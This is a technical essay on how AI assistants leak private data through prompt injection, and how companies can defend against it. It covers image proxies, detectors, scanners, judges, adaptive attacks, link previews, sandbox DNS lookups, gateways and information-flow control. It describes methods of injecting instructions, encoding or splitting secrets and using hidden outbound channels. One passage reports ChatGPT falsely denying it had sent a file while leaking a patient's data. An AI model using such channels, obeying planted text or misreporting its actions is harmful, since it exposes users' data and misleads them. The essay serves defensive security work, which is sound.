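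A shared proxy is a company server that fetches pictures for all users. It hides the user's network address and cookies from the site's owner, and it hides the site from anyone monitoring the user's connection. But the owner still receives a request for the picture's exact address. If the proxy has many users, the owner may not know whose assistant caused the request, unless the planted text reached only one person. The company also pays for the traffic.

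### CamoLeak

GitHub fetches outside pictures through a proxy of this kind, called Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed with a secret key. GitHub's CSP also blocked images from domains that GitHub didn't own. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw, found in June 2025, that let attackers get past both safeguards. As with ZombieAgent, they failed because the model could still choose among addresses, in this case ones that GitHub had already signed.

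Copilot Chat has the same access as the person using it, and instructions planted in a proposed code change could affect anyone who asked it about that change. In its tests, Legit Security extracted the description of an unfixed security flaw from a private project. It rates CamoLeak's severity 9.6 out of 10. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, lists an 8 October news report on CamoLeak.

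GitHub had fixed the flaw by 14 August by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* adds that GitHub also blocked this use of Camo. A cap on images would have left a login code or a short password at risk, and a ban on repeats would have protected them even less. Without images, the browser makes no automatic image requests for an observer to interpret, so *N* no longer matters for this channel. Users lose any diagrams and screenshots in the chat, which is a small loss in an assistant that answers mostly in text and code. They can still click links, which Legit Security had shown could also leak private code.

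## Detectors that look for attacks or secrets

A detector estimates whether a text or request is part of an attack, unlike allowlists and address checks, which apply fixed rules whether or not anyone is attacking. It can therefore miss attacks and flag harmless activity. Companies use three main types of detector.

| Detector | What it reads | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | An incoming email, page or file, in which it looks for planted instructions | What the assistant will do with the text, and often what the user asked for |
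| Scanner | An outgoing address, in which it looks for private data | Where the data came from, and data in a form it has no pattern for |
| Judge, usually a second language model | The user's task and the request that the assistant proposes | Private data conveyed by a request that looks reasonable |

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier gives each text a score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. No threshold perfectly separates attacks from harmless text, because web pages are full of ordinary instructions, such as button labels and help text, and an attacker can write a malicious instruction that looks like them.

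Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 replies in a million involve an attack, and that the classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. It catches 9 or 10 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms. In general, if a share π of replies involve an attack, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

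π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

which is 0.94% here. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless reply in 105,000.

Measured false-alarm rates are much higher than 0.1%. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 9,175 pairs of web pages. The pages in a pair were identical except that one contained planted instructions, most of them from live websites. The researchers trained a small detector and compared it with general-purpose models asked to classify the pages. The table applies their results for HTML pages to a million replies, 10 of which involve an attack. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

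| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| The researchers' own detector | 98% | 1.35% | 9.8 | 13,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% | 8 | 40,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 9.7 | 143,200 |

The researchers' detector had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection. The collection began with pages that an existing classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged, so it lacks attacks that both would miss, and the detection rates are probably too high. The false-alarm rates may also be too high, since flagged pages are likely to be harder to judge than average ones.

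The way Chen and colleagues built the collection gives a rough idea of how common false alarms are in real use. A browsing assistant's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages in just over a year. The researchers added pages that matched the text patterns, removed duplicates and had three models vote on each page. 58,036 pages passed the vote. Even if all of them had come from the classifier, about nine in ten of its alarms would have been false, assuming the models voted correctly.

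The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A thousand false alarms in a million replies do little harm if the chat program only leaves the images out of those replies. But if an employee has to read each flagged conversation, that many reviews are expensive and intrude on users' privacy.

### Scanners and disguised data

A scanner searches an outgoing address for recognisable private data, such as a card number, a word like "password" or an exact copy of a secret on the company's list. Some scanners also measure how random a value looks, because keys and passwords tend to be more random than words. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

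*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the value's characters that are the *i*-th symbol. A value of *n* characters has its highest entropy, log₂ *n*, when all its characters differ. A scanner with a threshold of 4 bits per character therefore never flags a value of 16 characters or fewer. A six-digit login code can't exceed 2.6 bits.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested scanners and other defences on an assistant that had a secret key in its context. They asked it to summarise web pages containing planted instructions. The assistant used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and the whole test ran on local machines. Over 480 runs, they varied where the instructions appeared on the page, whether a redirect led to the page, and whether the model was to send the key whole or in four pieces.

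The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these, its visible answer looked harmless, so a check of the answer alone would have missed the attack. The assistant did not contact the server in any of the 120 runs with harmless pages.

Splitting the key made the attack less reliable but harder to recognise. The assistant contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the key whole and in 185 of 240 when told to split it. These counts include any request to the server, so they don't show how often all four pieces arrived. The first request contained private data in 96.7% of runs with a whole key and 26.3% of runs with a split one. Lan and colleagues report a lower figure for split keys, 15.8%, across the first three requests together. Under their own definition it can't be lower, because the first three requests include the first, so the exact size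 of the drop is doubtful.

A scanner can catch data split across several requests in a session only if it examines them together. Lan and colleagues recommend doing this and limiting the number of requests.

They also compared defences in separate sets of 30 runs, using an attack that sent the key whole:

| Defence | Assistant tried to contact the server | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
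| Telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Check for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword scanner | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy scanner | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist worked even though the model tried to leak the key every time, but the test was easy because the attacker's domain was not on the list. The results for the two scanners are harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the keyword scanner was triggered in few runs because the model sometimes encoded the key, but an encoded key should have got past the scanner, and no request did. They also suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the entropy scanner was active. But as they describe it, that scanner checks an address after the model has written it, so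 it is unclear how it could have changed the model's behaviour. The entropy scanner had no attempts to block, so its 0% result is not evidence that it works.

The 88% leak rate does not transfer to current commercial assistants. Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by putting the key in plain view and giving the model few instructions. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions better. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, found the opposite for openly worded attacks. These succeeded 19.5% of the time against the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and never in 200 trials against GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 7B, the model used in *Silent Egress*, leaked in only 10% of their openly worded attacks, so the set-up accounts for much of the 88%. The allowlist result transfers better, because an allowlist refuses an unlisted domain whichever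 model wrote the address.

Rahman and Kim also tested scanners that knew the exact secret. When planted text asked GPT-4o for the secret, sometimes unchanged and otherwise disguised, the model leaked it in 56.7% of trials. A scanner that looked for exact copies reduced this only to 50.0%. A second scanner, which first reversed the disguises the researchers expected, stopped all of these leaks. But when they tried three encodings it was not built to reverse, 33.3% of trials leaked, and one of the encodings got through every time.

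Even a scanner that could recognize private text in every disguise would miss some leaks. In ZombieAgent, for example, the choice of which pages to open leaks the information, so the addresses contain no private text for the scanner to find.

Checks on content did much better in a different test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that the filter works against the disguises the attacker tried, but others might still get through, since Rahman and Kim's second scanner also had a perfect record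 until they tried an encoding it had no code to handle.

### Judges and the effect of wording

A judge compares the assistant's proposed request with the user's task. If the user wants a summary of an email, a request to an unknown website is suspicious. The decision is harder when the task requires requests to outside websites, such as comparing hotels, because the judge must decide whether each part of an address is necessary.

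Rahman and Kim's main experiment is evidence against relying on the assistant's own model to detect attacks or secrets as it works. They gave six models a made-up secret, told them to send it only to one trusted host, and had them summarise a web page. An attack counted as successful only if the model protected the secret when the page was clean and leaked it when the page contained planted instructions. All the tools were simulated, so no data left the machine.

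Openly worded instructions to leak information never worked on GPT-4o, but instructions that presented the same leak as a routine technical step worked in 40% of trials. Some of these disguised instructions always failed and others always succeeded. Disguising the leak also sharply raised the success rate for four of the other five models. The exception, Mistral 7B, leaked in about a quarter of trials with either wording.

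Small changes in wording had a large effect. Five paraphrases of one successful attack had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. Rahman and Kim calculate from these rates that an attacker who tried three of the paraphrases would succeed about 96% of the time, though the rates come from only ten trials of each. Inventing a new pretext that worked was much harder, as 13 new ones failed in all 130 trials.

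The researchers then removed the confidentiality rule to test whether the attacks had been overcoming it. GPT-4o still ignored every openly worded attack, and the success rate of the disguised ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Because the rule had made little difference, Rahman and Kim conclude that the disguised attacks worked because the model treated the planted step as part of its task, not because they overcame a refusal.

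A broader rule that banned sending the secret in any form stopped all 120 disguised attacks. When the researchers removed this general ban but kept the rule's list of forbidden actions, 39 of 80 attacks succeeded. The confidentiality rule can therefore matter, but its wording affects the result almost as much as the attack's wording does.

Rahman and Kim got better results with a separate check, which asked GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, only whether a page contained instructions to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 disguised attacks and no clean pages. The model's prompt described the kind of attack in the test, so Rahman and Kim treat this result as an upper limit. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising an attack and resisting it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed planted instructions, the same model flagged the page when asked separately to classify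 it.

These results support using a separate model but do not show that it can stop an attacker who prepares for it. MELON is a defence that checks whether an action depends on the user's request. It runs the task a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and if the same action appears in both runs, it treats the action as caused by planted text. This assumes that planted text has the same effect in both runs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past MELON in 76% of cases without using knowledge of its design and in 95% with full knowledge.

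Liang and colleagues found that judges also have trouble detecting leaks in which the choice of page reveals the secret, because each page is a reasonable one to visit.

### Attackers who adapt

A detection rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attempt that passes the detector still has to work on the model and get past the other safeguards.

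Real attempts are not independent, since a detector that catches one version of an attack will probably catch similar ones. The effect can be large, as results for Claude Opus 4.5 show, although they measure the model's resistance rather than a detector's. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. At the single-attempt rate, independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within a hundred.

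Attackers can do better by learning from each failure than by repeating similar attempts. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences by revising each attack according to how the defence responded. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Four of the 12 were detectors, and the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a company would normally hide. But people in a public competition with over 500 participants also got past every detector, though they often had less feedback.

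*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed each of eight defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time.

Some developers report better results for their own detectors. *PIShield* (2025) reports that its detector, which uses a language model's internal signals, missed few attacks designed to evade it. The paper's explanation is that text that fools the detector tends not to steer the assistant. *PromptArmor* (2025), whose detector has the same name as the security company, reports few misses and few false alarms against an automated attacker.

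The two goals may not conflict in general. Nasr and colleagues achieved both against another detector, Data Sentinel, evading it in every case while redirecting the model to a different task. The results for *PIShield* and *PromptArmor* may hold up, but the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also looked strong until someone else attacked them.

The newest models resist attacks better, but they too resist fewer as the attacker improves. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating AI agents search for planted text that would make a model perform an action unrelated to the user's task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios when the agents had 150 attempts and in 66 when they had 320. The other six models resisted in 1 to 10 scenarios when the agents had 320 attempts. When weaker models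 ran the attack, Argon resisted in 97% to 100% of scenarios within 150 attempts, so a good score may partly reflect a weak attacker.

Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the Gemini models' outside defences, and the actions were harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse them than a data leak. In a smaller test with Google's outside defences on, the attack succeeded against an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The scenarios and the attacking model also differed, so the lower rate doesn't show how much the defences helped.

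### Vendors' figures and current products

Anthropic publishes the most detailed results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its July figures for a test of indirect prompt injection. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent random trials, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. These figures predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

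Kurakin and colleagues cite a success rate below 1% for attacks taken from a public competition and used against Google's recent Gemini models. Those attacks were not developed against these models, which helps explain why the adaptive test gave such different results.

Comparing vendors is difficult because they test different things. In VentureBeat's spring 2026 comparison, Anthropic had published injection tests for four uses of its models, including coding and browsing. OpenAI had published one, which covered connected apps and used known attacks, and Google's model documents contained none. Even for one model, results depend on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

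In a small test reported in *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim tried disguised attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none of the 48 valid trials leaked the secret. The 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 7.4%, and the researchers could not tell whether the protection came from the model, a detector or something else. They looked for the secret only in the visible reply and did not test connected apps. GPT-4o's high leak rates therefore can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's, let alone those of newer models. The limits of their scanners still apply to these systems, because a scanner's ability to recognise an encoding doesn't depend on which model produced it.

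### The case for detectors

A detector that a determined attacker can evade may still prevent most attacks, because many attackers reuse old text or don't know which defences they face. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited layer for this reason. When Chen and colleagues replayed planted text from their collection against seven models, it succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts with revisions, success rates were between 31% and 95%. A detector is most useful against unrevised attacks, which attackers can repeat against thousands of users with almost no effort.

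Safeguards can reduce the damage even when an attacker keeps trying. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, they lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. This helps, but it isn't enough to protect a mailbox without a limit on where data can go.

Chen and colleagues' small detector cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general-purpose models. A company could run a cheap detector on everything and send only the flagged text to a slower model. The second check would remove some false alarms but could not catch attacks that the first had missed.

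Detectors also produce evidence of attacks. An attacker who makes 20 attempts against a detector that catches 95% of them sets off about 19 alarms. These may reveal the attack before it succeeds, or help the company find the attacker's account and other users who received the same text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* notes that Microsoft connects its detector, Prompt Shields, to its security monitoring service, Defender for Cloud. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) warns that without traceable logs it is hard to tell what caused a harmful action or to recover safely.

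Investigators can also use slower, more sensitive detectors than a live chat allows, because nobody is waiting for a reply. When researchers report a new attack, the company can search its stored logs for earlier uses of it. But to prevent a leak, a detector has to finish before the browser requests the image.

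## Places where the check is missing

A safeguard protects only the requests that pass through it, so OpenAI's exact-address check does nothing for an image in an app that never calls it. Embrace The Red calls this the last practical risk with the check, because some of OpenAI's own developers may not know it exists.

Such a system lacks complete mediation, a property that Saltzer and Schroeder named in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It means that a system checks every access to every object for authority. They were writing about computers shared by many people, where an object might be a file of salaries. In a chat assistant, the access is an outgoing request, so the system should send a request only after checking that it is allowed.

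Saltzer and Schroeder apply the principle to startup, failure recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also warn that a security goal is negative, because the system must prevent all unauthorised use, and that it is hard to prove that designers have anticipated every threat. Concentrating on one mechanism, even one that is logically impossible to defeat, can therefore create false confidence in the whole system.

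### Phone and desktop apps

In OpenAI's first check, from December 2023, ChatGPT's web app queried the server to find out whether an image address was safe. Every other app needed its own code to do the same. Embrace The Red found that the iPhone app did not send this query, and Willison (2023) noted the same gap.

Rehberger warned at the time that OpenAI would have to add the check to each app separately. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that new apps for macOS and Android still came out in 2024 without it. By then ChatGPT had a memory that carried over between chats, so instructions planted there could leak data from every later conversation.

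Rehberger reported the memory problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he demonstrated the complete leak. OpenAI fixed the macOS app that September, in version 1.2024.247. The fix closed the image channel, but a web page could still plant false memories. In his 2026 post, Rehberger describes the iPhone gap as no longer present but gives no date for the fix.

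Like ChatGPT, Claude's iPhone app had this gap. Willison (2024) reported in December that Anthropic had fixed an image leak in the app, and that mobile apps often have the same weakness.

A missing check is hard to notice because the app works well without it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use does not reveal this kind of error, since ordinary users do not try anything improper.

Rehberger thought OpenAI might have put the check in the app so that replies could stream quickly, and suggested moving it to the server, where it would protect every app. But a server that checks the model's text has to predict what each app's renderer will turn into an image, and EchoLeak exploited a mismatch of that kind. A company can avoid both problems by making its apps load images only through its own server. The server then checks each image the app requests before fetching it, so it doesn't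 have to predict what the app will render. The company also has to stop serving app versions that predate the change, because some users never update.

### Code editors and log viewers

Continue is an open-source assistant that programmers add to the code editor Visual Studio Code. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* describes how instructions planted in a code file could make Continue load an image whose address contained private data. Running the model on the programmer's own computer, which Continue allows, would not have prevented the leak, because the editor requests the image whichever model wrote the address.

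By default, Continue asked the user before its page-reading tool opened a web address. It loaded images without asking, even though an image request also sends an address to an outside server.

VerSprite, a security company, reported the flaw on 20 August 2025. Continue's developers replied the next day and released a fix within hours, in pre-release version 1.1.80. The extension now requires the user's approval before it loads an outside image, and it restricts access to certain files. VerSprite tested that version and confirmed the leak had stopped. The approval step still relies on the user's judgement, as OpenAI's link warnings do.

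Log viewers are easier to overlook because the assistant's users never see them. Companies store replies and show them again to developers investigating a fault, which is maintenance in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. The chat program's safeguards do not automatically apply to the viewer. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* reports a flaw in OpenAI's log viewer, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was working on a fix. The safest viewer displays each reply as plain text. Developers lose little, since they usually want to see exactly what the model wrote.

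### Link previews

Messaging services introduced automatic link previewing, which programmers call unfurling, for people who share links with each other. According to Slack's documentation, quoted in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Slack crawls any link it finds.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that a link preview makes the same kind of request as a click. That does little harm if a person chose the link, but if an assistant wrote the message, the request goes out before anyone has read it.

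The company that runs the assistant usually can't intercept a request made by the messaging service, and a content security policy (CSP) has no effect on it. The company can act only before it hands the message to that service.

Willison (2024), citing Rehberger, reports in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that an application can turn off previews for a Slack message by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false. The settings apply to one message at a time, so a developer who posts from several parts of a program can easily forget them in one. Posting every message through a single function that always includes them is safer.

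Other programs have one link preview setting for a whole messaging service. OpenClaw, an agent that people can control through messaging apps, left previews on by default in Telegram when PromptArmor tested it. One line in its configuration file turns them off. PromptArmor would also like messaging services to let people turn off previews for each chat or channel, which would protect users even if the assistant's developer did not know about the problem.

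Opting out of link previews stops only the automatic request. The user can still click the link, or paste it into another chat where previews are on. The company should also check the address and remove it from the message if it fails. Lan and colleagues point out that previews can also carry planted instructions to an assistant that reads their titles and descriptions.

### Domain-name lookups from a sandbox

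ChatGPT can write Python code and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had blocked the sandbox from connecting directly to the internet, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the sandbox could still look up domain names, and that these lookups were enough to send out private data.

To look up a host, a computer sends a query to a server called a resolver. If the resolver does not have the answer, it passes the query on until it reaches the server responsible for the host's domain, whose operator can read the full name. The sandbox can therefore send a name to an outside server without connecting to it, because it contacts only the resolver.

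Check Point Research found that the model did not block the transfer, because it treated the sandbox as unable to send data out. Users saw no warning either. When a customised version of ChatGPT sends information to an outside service by the official route, ChatGPT displays the data and its destination and asks for approval, but the lookups bypassed that step. In one test, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent their uploaded file anywhere. It denied this while their server was receiving a patient's name and medical assessment, so an assistant's own account of what it has sent is unreliable.

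OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point published its account on 30 March and did not explain how the fix works. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously, while Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* reports that it is unknown whether anyone did.

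If a sandbox needs no network, the simplest fix is to remove its resolver. If the code has to download software, the company can provide a resolver that answers queries for a short list of names and refuses all others without forwarding them. Or the sandbox can send the full address to another server, which checks it before doing the lookup.

The order of steps matters for every safeguard on outgoing requests. If a program looks up a host before comparing it with an allowlist, it may correctly refuse the connection, but the lookup has already sent the hostname out.

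### Checks on the first request only

Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, had a safeguard that could remove private data from a web address before Copilot requested the address. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) found that the safeguard applied only to the first request, and later ones went out unchanged. The attack needed one click on a link to Copilot and could continue after the user closed the chat. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the safeguard to make Copilot faster.

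Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published its findings in January 2026. The Hacker News notes that the flaw did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis advises vendors to apply their safeguards to repeated actions, follow-up requests and regenerated replies as well as to the first prompt.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend scepticism towards any proposal to speed up a system by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed. Nothing in Varonis' account suggests that Copilot stored a result, but letting one check cover a whole series of requests has the same fault.

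A program that has approved a complete address can safely store that result and reuse it for an identical address a minute later, since both requests send the same text. It should not extend the approval to other addresses on the host or to the rest of the conversation. When someone removes an address from the approved list, the program must also discard the stored result. If a user has personally approved a link, the approval should apply only to that user, because the address may contain someone else's data in another account.

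### One gateway for all requests

If a company adds the check to each app, editor and sandbox separately, it depends on every team remembering to do so. The company can instead send all outside requests through a gateway, a server that makes them on behalf of the other programs.

1. Network rules prevent the company's other servers and sandboxes from contacting outside hosts or resolvers themselves.
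2. A program that needs an outside page or picture sends the gateway the complete address and identifies itself, the user and the conversation.
3. The gateway checks the address against the company's policy before it looks up the host.
4. If the address passes, the gateway requests it, and repeats the check for every redirect.
5. If the address fails, the gateway refuses and records which program asked.

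The second step follows from complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder say requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Without knowing the source, the gateway could not apply a stricter rule to a sandbox than to the chat window, or prevent one user's approval from carrying over to another user.

Two of their other principles conflict here. Economy of mechanism favours a gateway, because reviewers can inspect one small program line by line far more easily than ten versions of the same check. But Saltzer and Schroeder also advise minimising any mechanism that all users share, since it may leak information between them and a mistake in it harms everyone. For example, a gateway that stores pages for several users must not return one person's private document to another. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. The gateway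 is the better choice for outgoing requests, because forgotten checks caused several of the leaks above, but it should be small and do little besides check them.

The gateway needs to refuse by default. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that when a system refuses everything it has not explicitly permitted, a mistake usually blocks something legitimate and users soon complain, whereas a mistake in a system that permits everything it has not explicitly refused lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. If OpenAI's apps had displayed no outside images until a server approved them, the first people to try the macOS app would have seen blank spaces instead of pictures. Images should also fail to load when the gateway is down, rather than load unchecked.

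Network rules on the company's servers do not apply to a user's phone or a messaging service, so the gateway needs another measure there to be effective.

| Place | What makes the request | How the company can apply the check |
|---|---|---|
| Web chat | The user's browser | A CSP that permits images only from the gateway |
| Phone or desktop app | The app | A picture loader that accepts only the gateway's address |
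| Code editor | The editor or its extension | The same kind of loader, or no outside images |
| Log viewer | The developer's browser | Plain text, with a CSP in case a renderer is added later |
| Messaging service | The service's own server | A check on each address before posting, with previews off |
| Code sandbox | The sandbox and its resolver | Network rules that cover lookups as well as connections |

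### Finding the gaps

Before a company can apply the table to its own products, it needs an inventory of renderers, meaning every program that displays the model's text or acts on an address in it. For each one, the inventory should list the team responsible, the markdown library it uses and the kinds of request it can make. Developers can find many renderers by searching their code for markdown libraries. They should also trace a stored reply through the company to find out who opens it, since a support dashboard or an emailed summary may not appear in the assistant's code.

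The inventory lists only what people remembered, so the company also has to test it. PromptArmor ran a public test of this kind for link previews, which has since ended. People asked their agents to post a link to PromptArmor's website, and a log on the site recorded whether a preview request arrived and what data came with it. The results could reveal a gap that neither the agent's developer nor the messaging app's developer had noticed, but they do not give a failure rate, because volunteers chose which combinations of agent and app to try.

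A company can run a similar test on its own products using a marker, an invented string that doesn't resemble private data. Developers write a fixed reply with an image address that contains the marker and points to a test server they control but the policy does not permit. They feed the reply directly to each renderer, using a different marker for each, then search the server's log for the markers to see which renderers leaked.

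Leaving the model out of the test is important because a well-trained model may refuse to write the address, and the test would then pass even if the renderer had no check. A second set of tests can use the whole assistant, but only the test with the fixed reply shows what happens when the model fails to refuse.

Developers have to test for DNS lookups as well as connections, so they also need the log from the test domain's DNS server. They should repeat requests within one session to find out whether a check covers only the first. Some previews and scans happen minutes after a message arrives, so developers should keep monitoring for a while after the reply appears.

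Each run also needs a picture that the policy permits, so that developers can distinguish a working check from a test that did not run. If that picture fails to load, the renderer may be broken or offline, and the absence of the marker does not show that the check works.

Software teams call this a regression test when they automate it to check that an old fault has not returned. A company should run it before every release and whenever it updates a markdown library, and should not release a new app until the test covers it. That last rule would have caught the ChatGPT apps of 2024, whose fault OpenAI already knew about from the iPhone, but would have missed the sandbox lookups unless somebody had first thought of a lookup as a request.

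## Removing the channel or limiting what can enter it

A gateway still has to decide whether to allow each address it receives, and its rules can be wrong. A company can rely less on those rules if it loads no outside images, shows the user what data is about to leave, or tracks where data came from and refuses to send private data when untrusted text may have prompted the request.

### No outside images

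If the chat program never loads outside images, an image address can't carry data out, whatever the model writes in it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a filter in the Gemini assistant that identifies outside image addresses and does not render them. Google says EchoLeak's image leak therefore does not apply to Gemini. GitHub made a similar choice for Copilot Chat after CamoLeak.

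A renderer that has no code for loading outside images is safer than a filter, which can miss an image. A Content Security Policy (CSP) that blocks outside images serves as a backup.

A product that needs pictures can have the application choose them instead of the model. A travel assistant, for example, could work as follows:

1. The user searches for hotels. Before the model reads any private data, the application downloads a picture for every result.
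2. The application stores the pictures on the company's server and numbers them.
3. The model reads the user's booking emails and writes a reply, which can refer to a picture only by its number.
4. The chat program replaces each number with the stored picture.

The hotels' websites receive requests only in the first step, when nothing in the emails can influence those requests. If the application instead waited and downloaded only the pictures the model chose, those choices could leak data, as in ZombieAgent. Downloading the pictures in advance means that the company pays to store some that nobody sees, and that the assistant can't add one it discovers later.

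Links remain a problem under either design. Google uses Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, to remove links that look suspicious. An attacker's new domain may not yet have a bad reputation, so a link to it could get through and leak data if the user clicked it.

### Asking the user about the data

OpenAI's warning for unverified links shows the user an address, but an approval request can also show the data itself. OpenAI says it does this for the small applications that ChatGPT creates in Canvas, its editing workspace. They run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but Microsoft requires the user to approve the text and send it. Gemini lists the calendar events it is about to delete and asks for confirmation.

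The Outlook approval is easy to judge because the user asked for an email, knows the recipient and can read the whole text. An image request is much harder to judge because the user didn't ask for it and the address may contain encoded data. A developer can make this easier by having the model supply the data as plain text, which the program displays and encodes only after the user approves. Ordinary code should produce the approval message, because the model's description of its actions may be false, as it was when ChatGPT denied sending a file to Check Point's server.

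Even a clear message can't reveal data that the model conveys through its choice of pages.

Frequent requests for approval also wear people down. Lan and colleagues say that asking about every network request does not scale. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, say that approval also lets the attacker target a person's judgement. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft calls checking risky actions with the user the last line of defence. Approval is best kept for rare actions that the user understands, such as sending an email, and is a poor fit for images.

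### Information-flow control

A program can make many of these decisions itself if it knows where the data came from. Information-flow control attaches labels to data that stay with it as it moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label records whether the data is trusted. When the program combines two pieces of data, only people who could read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was.

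Suppose Anna asks her assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. Someone has planted a request in the email to find a login code in her inbox and send it out in an image address. In a simple design, the model reads everything in one conversation:

| What happens | Who may read the conversation | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna asks for the summary | Anyone | Yes |
| The program adds the supplier's email | Anna and the supplier | No |
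| The model follows the planted request, and the program adds her bank's message with the code | Anna | No |
| The model asks for an image from an outside server | Anna | No |

After the third step, the permitted readers are {Anna, supplier} ∩ {Anna, bank} = {Anna}. Before the program makes a request, it applies two rules:

- **Integrity:** Untrusted data must not have influenced the request.
- **Confidentiality:** Everyone who will receive the data must be a permitted reader.

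The image request breaks both, so the program refuses it without having to recognise the planted text or the address as malicious.

The confidentiality rule alone could still let planted text trigger actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file. The integrity rule alone could let Anna have the assistant send private data to anyone, provided no untrusted text had entered the conversation. Costa and colleagues treat that as intentional sharing. A company can refuse requests that break either rule, or only those that break both. The looser policy lets the assistant open a page that a stranger recommends, as long as the request contains nothing private.

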